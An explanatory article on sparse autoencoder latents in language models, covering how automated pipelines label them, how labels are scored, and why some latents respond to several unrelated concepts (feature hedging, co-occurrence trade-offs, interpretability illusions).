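# Sparse autoencoder features that do not fit a single short label

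## How sparse autoencoder latents get their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer of the model computes for one token (a word or a piece of a word). The SAE has a large set of units called latents, often many thousands, and rebuilds that list as a sum of a few of them. A second language model then reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a label for it, such as "legal terms and court case references". People use the labels to find where a model represents a concept, or to choose a latent to strengthen or suppress.

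A short label describes many latents well, but not all. A latent may respond to several unrelated things, to a combination of concepts, or to a single token or position in the text. It may also respond to a concept but fail to activate on some examples of it, for reasons the concept doesn't explain. A label that fits a latent in one SAE may fit no latent in a larger SAE trained on the same model. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly exact idea of what a latent is and what a label means.

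### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A neuron is a single number in a layer's output. It would be the obvious unit to label if many neurons were not polysemantic, which means that they respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

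The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, i.e. its own weighted combination of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions must overlap, so the presence of one feature produces a little spurious signal along others. This interference does limited harm as long as the features are sparse, with only a few present on any one token.

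Researchers use an SAE to reverse the packing. Write x for the model's activation on one token. The encoder computes a number for each latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the direction that the encoder reads for that latent, cᵢ is a bias that sets its threshold, b is an offset common to all latents, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The latent fires when fᵢ(x) is above zero. The decoder then builds x̂, a reconstruction of the original activation:

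x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each firing latent adds its own decoder direction dᵢ, scaled by how strongly it fires. Training adjusts all these parameters so as to lower a loss:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of the activations. Bricken and colleagues used a loss of this form, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with small differences in the architecture. Both groups fix the length of each dᵢ at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, with no gain in sparsity. Some other SAEs have no sparsity penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations on each token.

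Training favours accurate reconstruction from few latents, and neither term of the loss refers to concepts. Researchers hope that the latents that minimise this loss will match the features the model itself uses. Cunningham and colleagues give some support for this by citing empirical and theoretical work in which reconstruction with a sparsity penalty recovers the features that generated the data. For a language model, though, nobody has a list of the true features to compare the latents against.

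The designer of an SAE chooses its dictionary size, or width, which is the number of latents. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) worked with SAEs of about 131,000 latents on Google's Gemma 2 9b model. L0 ranged from 30 to 66 depending on the layer, so more than 99.9% of the latents were off on an average token.

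### Firing and contribution can come apart

In most SAEs, a latent's encoder direction wᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ are separate sets of parameters, so it is wrong to treat them as a single "latent's direction". The encoder direction determines when the latent fires, and the decoder direction determines what it then contributes to the reconstruction.

In a comment published alongside the paper by Bricken and colleagues, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described replicating their work on another one-layer model. He found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. His explanation is that detecting a feature and representing it are different problems, since detection has to exclude interference from similar features.

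Suppose a model uses two underlying features whose directions, g₁ and g₂, each have length one and overlap, with g₁ · g₂ = 0.5. A latent for the first feature should add g₁ to the reconstruction, so g₁ is its best decoder direction. But if its encoder also used g₁, it would register a signal of 0.5 whenever the second feature was present alone at strength 1. Using g₁ − 0.5g₂ in the encoder avoids this false signal. Its dot product with g₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and its dot product with g₁ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which a larger weight brings back up to 1. So even in this ordinary case, the best direction for detecting the feature is 30 degrees from the direction that represents it.

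Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, partly to remove the ambiguity over which direction counts as the learned one. Tying the weights this way did not reduce performance on the residual stream (the running sum that passes from layer to layer in a language model), but they observed some loss of performance on the output of the model's MLP layers.

Studying only the passages on which a latent fires shows what its encoder detects, which may differ from what its decoder adds when the weights are untied. A latent whose decoder direction closely matches a concept may not fire on some passages where the concept is present, for instance because a more specific latent supplies the concept there (feature absorption). A latent that fires on a narrow pattern may also add something broader than that pattern.

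### From activating passages to a phrase

Researchers first used language models to label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons they studied in GPT-2 XL. Cunningham and colleagues then applied the same procedure to SAE latents. The more recent pipeline of Paulo and colleagues follows the same basic steps, changing mainly the choice of passages and the scoring.

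Labeling starts with collecting passages. Paulo and colleagues ran the model and its SAE over a sample of 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent fired. Even a sample this large gives little evidence about many latents in a wide SAE. In the SAEs with 131,000 latents, 30% of the latents in an average layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% never fired. In the SAEs with 16,000 latents, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times.

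Next, an explainer model reads some of the passages. Here it was Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70b Instruct, which saw 40 passages of 32 tokens per latent. Delimiters marked the tokens on which the latent fired, and a list after each passage gave the strength of each activation. The explainer returned a short phrase for each latent. The estimated cost was $200 per million latents at the prices of the time.

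The explainer's instructions call for a concise description, allow it to leave out uninformative examples, and include the line "Do not make lists of possible interpretations." These instructions are reasonable if each latent has one meaning, but they probably discourage the explainer from reporting every meaning of a latent that has several.

The choice of passages also affects the label, though less visibly. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest activations are on passages about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Given only the top passages, the explainer wrote a label about the concept of a buffer. Given passages sampled across the whole range of activation, it wrote a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The wider label predicted the latent's firing better, with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.93 on the two main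 tests, against 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. For a latent that fires on passages about food, the top passages worked better. They produced a clear label that scored 0.89 on both tests, while the broader sample produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored little better than chance. No sampling rule is right for every latent, although the broad sample did better on average over several hundred latents.

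### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

These pipelines also use a language model to check the label. This judge receives the label without the passages that produced it and predicts where the latent fires in other text. In the original test, called simulation, the judge (or simulator) predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A typical test set mixes excerpts containing the latent's highest activations with random excerpts.

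Most neurons scored badly. In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, give an average of 0.147 for neurons in the tenth layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE latents scored better than neurons, most clearly in early layers, but the individual scores were uneven. Of the first five latents in one of their SAEs, one labelled as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one labelled "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The best of the five scored 0.57 and had a label in two parts, the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns.

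Simulation remains common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), lists eleven studies that use it. But it is slow and demanding for the judge, and Paulo and colleagues argue that much of this effort is wasted on latents. A latent is off almost everywhere, so whether it fires accounts for most of the variation in its activity. They conclude that a label should serve as a yes-or-no classifier, and they propose several less demanding tests on this basis. The two most useful here are detection and fuzzing.

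In detection, the judge reads five whole, unmarked passages at a time and says whether the latent fires anywhere in each. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge says whether the latent fires on the marked tokens. EleutherAI, the research group most of these authors belong to, described an early version of both tests in 2024. For its fuzzing test, the group drew seven activating passages from each tenth of a latent's activation range. It marked five of them correctly, and in the other two it marked tokens where the latent does not fire.

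The tests require different knowledge, so a label can pass one and fail the other. The label for one latent in Gemma 2 9b, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could confirm that a marked "is" was the right sort of verb. But the label gave it little help with unmarked passages, because such verbs occur in nearly every passage and the latent fires on only some of them.

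With equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, a judge that guesses will score about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues found median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection in an SAE with 131,000 latents, against 0.51 on both tests for labels assigned at random. So the typical label helps predict when its latent fires, but leaves much of the firing unpredicted. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the labels (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). All these scores have biases that matter most for latents that are hard to describe, mainly because a randomly chosen passage is seldom close enough to the label to test it.

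### The label as a classifier

An accuracy of 0.75 can conceal two quite different faults. The latent may fire in places that the label does not cover, or the label may cover places where the latent does not fire. If one treats the label as a classifier of the latent's firing, each fault has its own measure:

- Label recall is the share of the latent's activating contexts that the label correctly predicts.
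- Label precision is the share of contexts matching the label in which the latent does fire.

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall because it covers every case in which the latent fires, but low precision because it also covers many in which the latent is off. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Its precision is high, but its recall is low because it misses "stop" after "won't". Overly broad labels are an old concern in this work. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the generated explanations were too broad.

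Often both faults occur at once. Take an invented latent with the label "months of the year", and eight passages to test it on.

| Passage | Matches the label? | Latent fires? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ends in March. | yes | yes | hit |
| She was born in October. | yes | yes | hit |
| By August the river was dry. | yes | yes | hit |
| The trial opens in June. | yes | no | false alarm |
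| Snow fell on 3 January. | yes | no | false alarm |
| The soldiers march at dawn. | no | yes | miss |
| He repaired the kitchen tap. | no | no | correct "off" |
| Prices rose again. | no | no | correct "off" |

The latent fires in four passages, and three of them match the label, so label recall is 3/4 = 0.75. Five passages match the label, and the latent fires in three of them, so label precision is 3/5 = 0.60. The last two rows affect neither recall nor precision, but they do count toward plain accuracy, which is 5/8 here. Adding 92 more passages like the one about the kitchen tap would raise accuracy to 97/100 without improving the label.

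Many papers run the comparison in the opposite direction, which swaps precision and recall. They start from a concept, such as months, and measure how well the latent classifies it, treating the latent's firing as the prediction and the concept as the truth. The latent's recall is the share of month passages in which it fires, 3/5, which equals the label's precision. The latent's precision is the share of its firings that fall on months, 3/4, which equals the label's recall. So if a paper reports that a latent has low recall for its concept, the label has low precision.

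Bricken and colleagues use another pair of terms, calling a latent specific if the concept is usually present when the latent is on (high label recall), and sensitive if the latent is usually on when the concept is present (high label precision). Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so the label "Arabic script" has a recall of 0.81. Only 25% of the tokens with the faintest activations are Arabic, compared with 98% of those with activations above 5. Raising the threshold for what counts as firing therefore improves label recall but lowers label precision, because fewer Arabic tokens meet it. Even without a threshold, the latent did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent for Arabic script did.

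A label can have a high simulation score and still do poorly on these measures. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the text fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average the labels missed half of the text that made the neurons fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not on one about Thursday. The figures do not carry over to SAE latents, because they describe neurons and the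 labels come from the earliest version of the method.

Recall and precision, like detection and fuzzing, concern only the encoder. The explainer labels a latent based on where it fires, and the judge uses the label to predict where it fires, so even a perfect score would not test the decoder's contribution. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in a late layer of Gemma 2 9b that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the text that activates it. For such cases, they propose labels that describe the latent's effect on the output, which are tested separately using text the model generates while the experimenter alters the latent. In their data, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than latents with high ones.

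Huang and colleagues formalise the ordinary kind of label, which describes inputs, as the claim that a unit's activation is above zero if and only if an input belongs to the set of strings that the label picks out. This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. A list of every passage on which the latent fires would have perfect recall and precision on those passages but would be useless. A useful label has to name a concept, a property that a person can state and then recognise in new text. Even ordinary phrases can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues point out that readers may disagree over whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some neurons may behave in ways that no succinct description can capture, or may represent concepts for which people have no words. A short label allows for neither possibility, because it amounts to the claim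 that one statable concept is present exactly when the latent fires.

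## Latents that respond to several unrelated concepts

A polysemantic latent fires on several unrelated concepts that no single concept covers without also covering much else. For example, a hypothetical latent might fire on every academic citation, every passage of Korean and every HTTP request in a corpus, and on nothing else. Citations make up half of its activating passages, Korean 30% and HTTP requests 20%. The label "academic citations" has a label precision of 1 but a label recall of 0.5. The wider label "text other than ordinary English prose" raises recall to 1, but its precision is poor because it also covers French, source code, tables and other text on which the latent does not fire. Only the list "citations, Korean or HTTP requests" does well on both. PRISM and other multi-label methods try to produce descriptions of this kind.

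A latent is polysemantic when knowing some of the things it fires on doesn't help predict the others. Needing a list to describe it isn't quite enough, since almost any concept can be written as a list of its instances, as "months of the year" can be written as twelve words. Someone who has seen a latent fire on January, March and October can guess that it will fire on June, but someone who has seen one fire on citations and Korean text would probably not guess that it also fires on HTTP requests. A practical test is to hold back one group of activating passages, write a label from the others, and check whether the label covers the held-back group without also covering a lot of text on which the latent is off.

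### Hard cases for the definition

A latent for one broad concept can look as if it responds to several unrelated ones. A latent for places of worship might fire on passages about a French cathedral, a Shinto shrine and the budget of a synagogue committee, which share almost no vocabulary. The label passes a test on new passages if the latent also fires on a Sikh gurdwara. If it fires on museums but not on mosques, the label fit only the first few passages.

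Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, distinguish polysemous words, which have several meanings, from polysemantic units, which have several functions. A latent that fires on "space" in both "outer space" and "the space between his teeth" covers two meanings, but the label "the word 'space'" fits it. It is therefore not polysemantic by the definition used here, because a person can state and recognise a particular word. It would be polysemantic if it also fired on "orbit" and "gap", since that label would then no longer fit.

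Many latents, such as the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues, activate strongly on one clear concept and weakly on other text. If the weak activations have no pattern, a higher threshold removes them and the label is basically right. If they include a second recognisable concept, the latent is a disjunction of concepts that activate it with different strengths. Weak activations add little to the reconstruction, but they count in full for anyone who uses the latent as a yes-or-no detector.

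In the hardest case, the model treats a set of inputs alike, but people have no name for what the inputs share. Every human reader will then find the held-back group unpredictable, as they would with a true disjunction, so reading more passages can't distinguish the two cases.

### Feature hedging

Training an SAE can produce polysemanticity, even though SAEs were meant to remove it. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* how reconstruction error alone can favour a mixed latent. They call it feature hedging when an SAE with too few latents merges parts of correlated underlying features.

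Their simplest model has two underlying features with perpendicular directions g₁ and g₂, each with strength 1 when present. The first feature appears alone on 20% of inputs and with the second on 5%, and the second never appears alone. The SAE has a single latent, which ideally would represent the first feature and ignore the second. After training, the latent's encoder and decoder directions both included g₂ at about a quarter of the weight of g₁.

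A short calculation shows why. Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same direction, of length one, tilted by an angle θ from g₁ towards g₂. The squared error is sin²θ when the first feature is alone and 1 − sin 2θ when both are present. The average error is therefore

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

With no tilt, the loss is 0.050. It reaches its minimum of 0.038 at a tilt of about 13 degrees, where tan 2θ = 0.5. The second feature then has 0.24 times the weight of the first, which agrees with the trained SAE. For a small tilt, the increase in loss on inputs with one feature is proportional to the square of the angle, while the decrease on inputs with both is proportional to the angle. Some tilt therefore always lowers the total loss in this set-up, however rarely the second feature occurs.

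This latent still fires exactly where the first feature is present, because the second never occurs alone. Its label would be correct, even though its direction includes part of the second feature. A latent can fire on either feature only if the second sometimes occurs without the first. Chanin and colleagues tested this by making the second feature present on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it. The latent again mixed the two when the sparsity penalty was weak (a coefficient of 0.001), but not when it was strong (0.1), because a mixed latent now fires on extra inputs, which increases the penalty. When they reversed the two percentages, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't remove it. When the features were independent, the latent didn't mix them. An SAE with a latent for each feature also recovered the features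 correctly when they were merely correlated.

To look for hedging in language models, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2b and Llama 3.2 1b, added 64 new latents to each, and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training each original SAE on the same text. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the movement along random directions. The result was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it stayed above zero even at 65,536. Random directions are a lenient baseline because new latents point to where the model's activations vary, and old latents may drift that way for reasons other than hedging. The large effect in narrow SAEs is therefore better evidence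 of hedging than the small effect in wide ones.

In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to CSS files (style sheets for web pages), and the old latent that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. These concepts are closely related, as expected, because hedging depends on features occurring together. Hedging therefore explains a latent that mixes neighbouring topics better than one that fires on citations and Korean. Interference is probably the better explanation for unrelated groups. A feature without its own latent may happen to overlap with another latent's encoder direction and activate it. The toy model rules out this overlap by design because its features are perpendicular.

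Making the SAE wider reduces hedging but increases feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Matryoshka SAEs nest dictionaries of increasing width to counter absorption, but their narrow inner levels hedge more. To balance hedging against absorption, Chanin and colleagues gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next wider one. The resulting SAE did better on three benchmark measures than an ordinary SAE or a standard matryoshka one. The researchers don't expect any single weighting to eliminate both problems.

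### The rate-distortion-polysemanticity trade-off

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give a more general account. They borrow two terms from the theory of data compression. The rate is the average number of latents that fire, i.e. L0, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which they define by comparing latents with known underlying features:

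P = average over latents of (1 − the largest squared cosine similarity with any underlying feature)

A latent that points exactly along one feature contributes 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular features contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of three contributes 2/3.

Their most general result is that, for a given limit on distortion, requiring a lower P cannot reduce the lowest achievable rate. Likewise, for a given limit on rate, it cannot reduce the lowest achievable distortion. This is because a stricter requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the best of a smaller set cannot beat the best of a larger set that contains it. The result holds for any data and any family of SAEs, but it doesn't show that a lower P always requires a higher rate or more distortion. Mencattini and colleagues call greater monosemanticity "never a free lunch", which is stronger than their theorem,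 though they also acknowledge that for some data neither has to increase.

In a simplified model, features are perpendicular and either on or off, and each latent adds a sum of whole features. In a monosemantic SAE, each feature present on an input either has a latent that fires for it, which adds one to the rate (the number of active latents), or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds one to the distortion (the squared error). Rate plus distortion therefore equals the average number of features present, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. A latent that adds two features at once avoids this tradeoff because it removes two units of error while adding only one to the rate.

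Whether such a latent is useful depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and two SAEs, each with two latents that can fire on the same input. One SAE has separate latents for B and C. The other has a latent for C and a joint latent that fires when A and B are both present and adds both to the reconstruction. The frequencies below are invented, and the errors are calculated from the rules of the model.

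| Features present | Share of inputs | Error with latents for B and C | Error with a joint A-B latent and one for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

The monosemantic SAE has an average error of 0.30 and the mixed one 0.12. The mixed SAE also uses fewer latents, 0.59 per input against 0.66. In general, Mencattini and colleagues find that the joint latent gives the lower error when

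p(A and B only) + p(all three) > p(B only) + p(B and C only)

The left side is the probability that A and B occur together, and the right side is the probability that B occurs without A. So the condition holds when A occurs in more than half of the cases where B does. Here A occurs in 78% of them.

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence, not correlation, produces the mixing, and that earlier explanations based on correlation are at best a proxy. The inequality gives this conclusion some support. Two independent features that are each present on 60% of inputs meet the condition with no correlation, while a feature present on 1% of inputs that accompanies B 30% of the time is strongly correlated with B but doesn't meet it. But SAEs are designed for sparse features, and if A is rare, it can accompany B more than half the time only when the two are strongly correlated. In practice,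 then, the two explanations will often apply to the same pairs. The cut-off at one half also depends on the rule that a latent must add whole features. In the model of Chanin and colleagues, a latent can tilt slightly, and a weaker association is enough to cause this.

The joint latent in this example has a P of 0.5, but it fires only when A and B are both present, so it is a conjunction and the label "A and B" fits it. P measures mixed directions, and the encoder determines whether a latent with a mixed direction is a disjunction, firing on A or B. If the encoder responds to both directions, either feature alone will activate the latent when the threshold is low, but only the pair will when it is high. The theory therefore explains why training favours mixtures, but leaves open how many of them an explainer would be unable to label.

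The same group trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 features in six dimensions, varying the number of active latents and adding a penalty for mixing. As predicted, lower polysemanticity came with a higher rate or more distortion. They argue that better architectures and optimisers alone cannot remove this tradeoff, and that researchers should pay more attention to which concepts occur together in the training data. This suggestion is reasonable for a narrow SAE, but they have not yet shown that controlling the data works for a language model.

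Mencattini and colleagues also used the theory to test existing measures of interpretability. The underlying features of a real model are unknown, so researchers cannot compute P and use substitutes instead. Mencattini and colleagues reason that a good substitute should follow the same trade-off. They took nine metrics from SAEBench, a public suite of SAE evaluations, and compared pairs of SAEs trained on a Gemma model in which one SAE's rate and distortion were both no higher than the other's. They expected that SAE to be at least as polysemantic as the other, and counted how often each metric implied the opposite. A metric unrelated to the trade-off would do so in about half the pairs.

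No metric clearly passed. Among SAEs that keep the k largest activations, sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can classify known concepts, did best but put 35% of pairs in the wrong order. A measure of feature splitting was wrong for 44% of pairs, and the automated label score, which uses a language model to evaluate the labels, was wrong for 89%. Among SAEs that use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, the label score was wrong for 99% of pairs, and only the splitting measure did better than chance.

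The audit shows that label scores tend to rise as SAEs get sparser and more accurate. That could mean the scores miss polysemanticity, or that such SAEs really have cleaner latents. The audit doesn't establish which, because the theorem compares the least polysemantic SAEs possible under two different sets of limits, not any two trained SAEs. A badly trained SAE can be worse than another on rate, distortion and polysemanticity all at once, and the audit would then count a perfect measure's ordering as wrong. The SAEs also need to come from one fixed family, since a wider dictionary may improve all three quantities. The paper describes its audit as evidence of misalignment, not a definitive measurement of interpretability.

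### How the choice of passages affects the verdict

Concern about misleading examples is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) read the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The sentences from each source would have supported a confident label on their own. In Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of coats and briefcases.

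To see how common this was, they searched 624,712 sentences from four corpora for the ten that most activated each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions in activation space. They added 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set, without knowing whether it was random. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

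The sentences that most strongly activated random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, even though there is no reason to think the model uses directions chosen at random. A clear pattern among a unit's strongest activations is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents a concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons why a direction can seem to represent a different concept in each corpus. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each corpus. Sentences in one neighbourhood tend to be alike, which produces a pattern even if the direction means nothing. Annotators also see patterns that aren't there, and some found almost three times as many per direction as others. Some directions may still be meaningful. The frequency of some words rose or fell steadily along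 a neuron's direction in all four corpora, though this was true of only 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs.

Unlike these BERT neurons, a latent is off on most text. A BERT neuron has top ten activating examples in any corpus, and these can mislead, whereas a latent that never fires on novels has no such examples in a corpus of novels. But a latent that fires on both Korean and citations will still seem to respond only to citations in a corpus without Korean. One remedy is to mix several corpora, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does.

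*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* also acknowledges that the illusion can persist if a unit's strongest activations all come from one kind of text. The BERT results suggest this happens often. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap, so the top ten from the combined corpora would have come entirely from one of them.

Differences in activation strength can also hide a latent's second concept within a single corpus, as with the latent for buffers and Buffy that Paulo and colleagues describe. Sampling from every level of activation helped in that case, and sampling separately from each corpus would help with the BERT problem.

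Scoring can also mistake several unrelated concepts for one. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures monosemanticity by showing a language model the passages that most strongly activate a latent, then asking whether another activating passage fits the same concept. This can reveal a second concept if the test passages include weaker activations. But as described, all the test passages activate the latent, so the model isn't penalized for choosing a very broad concept.

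### Measurements of monosemanticity

Minegishi and colleagues test whether an SAE separates the senses of a word, without using labels. Their test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they find the latent that fires most strongly on the target word. The two sentences in a pair should have the same top latent if the word's meaning is the same, and different ones if it differs.

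Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly on its fourth layer. Accuracy rose with dictionary size and levelled off at about 64 times the width of the layer, or roughly 49,000 latents. SAEs with the ordinary ReLU did best on F1, which combines precision and recall. JumpReLU SAEs, whose latents stay off below a threshold, came second, and top-k SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, came last. JumpReLU and top-k were designed to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction, so they conclude that improving this balance need not give cleaner latents. The comparison was narrow, however. The top-k SAEs kept 96, 192 or 384 latents active, well above the L0 of the Gemma SAEs that Paulo and colleagues labelled, and by default the training text came from the same dataset as the test.

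A word's top latent can also depend on something other than the word's sense. Minegishi and colleagues checked what the latents represented by looking at which output tokens each one promoted. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and for "space" as the gap between teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list began with "oons", "istics" and "oon", with "park" further down. These look more like the endings of "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so the latent may well follow the word's spelling, though Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering. They acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than meaning.

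A perfect score on this test wouldn't rule out polysemantic latents. An SAE could use one latent for outer space and another for gaps, while the first also fired on Korean and the second on citations. The test doesn't measure what else these latents respond to. In one of the group's own controls, an SAE whose latents fire at random reaches the highest possible score for giving different meanings different latents, so the group advises against relying on that score alone.

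Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs with the neurons they replace. They used datasets with labelled classes, such as parts of speech or news topics, and identified the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of these units in Gemma 2 2b, about 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents, and a still smaller share in one with 65,000.

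Shared units aren't necessarily polysemantic, though. A latent for medical text would be active on both nouns and verbs and still have a single meaning. Fereidouni and colleagues raise a different objection to their own count. A unit may fire on several classes but at clearly different strengths, so they measured how far apart each unit's activation distributions were, on a scale from 0 (identical for every class) to 1 (no overlap). For news topics, the average was 0.37 for neurons, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for the larger. The gain was much smaller for emotions, from 0.32 for neurons to 0.43 and 0.45 for the two SAEs. In all five datasets, neurons had the lowest average and the larger SAE the highest.

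These figures suggest that SAEs reduce mixing, but they probably overstate the reduction. A unit scores 1 if all its activations fall in one class, and a latent that fires only a few times in a dataset can meet that condition by chance. Separation by strength is also a generous standard, because a latent that fires weakly on sport and strongly on business still fires on both. A label that names only business will not cover the sport passages.

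Their attempts to suppress one class while leaving the others intact give some idea of how mixing affects concept removal in practice. Weakening each unit according to how typical its activation was of the target class worked better on SAEs than on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching the relevant units off entirely worked better on SAEs in only 19 of 40. If each latent responded to only one class, switching it off should have been enough to show the SAE's advantage.

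For images, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that sparser and wider SAEs scored higher on a measure of monosemanticity, which the researchers also checked against human judgements. They left extending the measure to text for future work. For language, the measurements consistently show that SAE latents are less mixed than neurons and that greater width helps up to a point, but none of them gives the share of latents that respond to any of several unrelated concepts.

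### A flawed dictionary or a missing concept

The activating passages of a latent may fall into groups with nothing apparent in common because the dictionary has merged features that the model keeps separate. Alternatively, the model may treat the groups alike for a reason that people have no concept for, in which case the latent is correct and only the label fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists "Interpretation vs. Truth: The Ontology Question" among the field's open problems. Hedging makes the first explanation plausible for narrow SAEs, but it doesn't establish which explanation is true of any particular latent.

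Geometry can help show whether a latent that fires on two concepts, A and B, mixes them or captures something they share. A researcher can train a linear probe for each concept and compare the probe directions with the latent's decoder direction. If the model's activations for A and B lie along two distinct directions and the decoder direction falls between them, the latent is probably a mixture. If both sets of activations have a strong component along the decoder direction, the SAE has found something the model represents in both, though that component could be a by-product that later layers ignore.

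The researcher can address that doubt by removing the latent's contribution from passages in each group and comparing how the output changes. If the latent represents a single concept that the researcher has missed, removing it should have a similar effect in both groups, such as a shift towards the same kind of continuation. If the latent is a mixture, replacing its contribution with the A direction on A passages and the B direction on B passages should preserve the model's behaviour at least as well as the original latent did. A difference in effects alone would be weaker evidence of a mixture, because one feature can have different effects in different contexts.

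Another check is to train a wider SAE. If the latent splits into one latent for A and one for B, and its old direction loses the component that a new latent now represents, hedging is a likely explanation. A split alone isn't conclusive, though, because a latent for a general concept can also split into more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Finding the same mixture in a second SAE of the same size isn't conclusive either, because a real but unnamed concept and a mixture caused by features occurring together in the data should both reappear.

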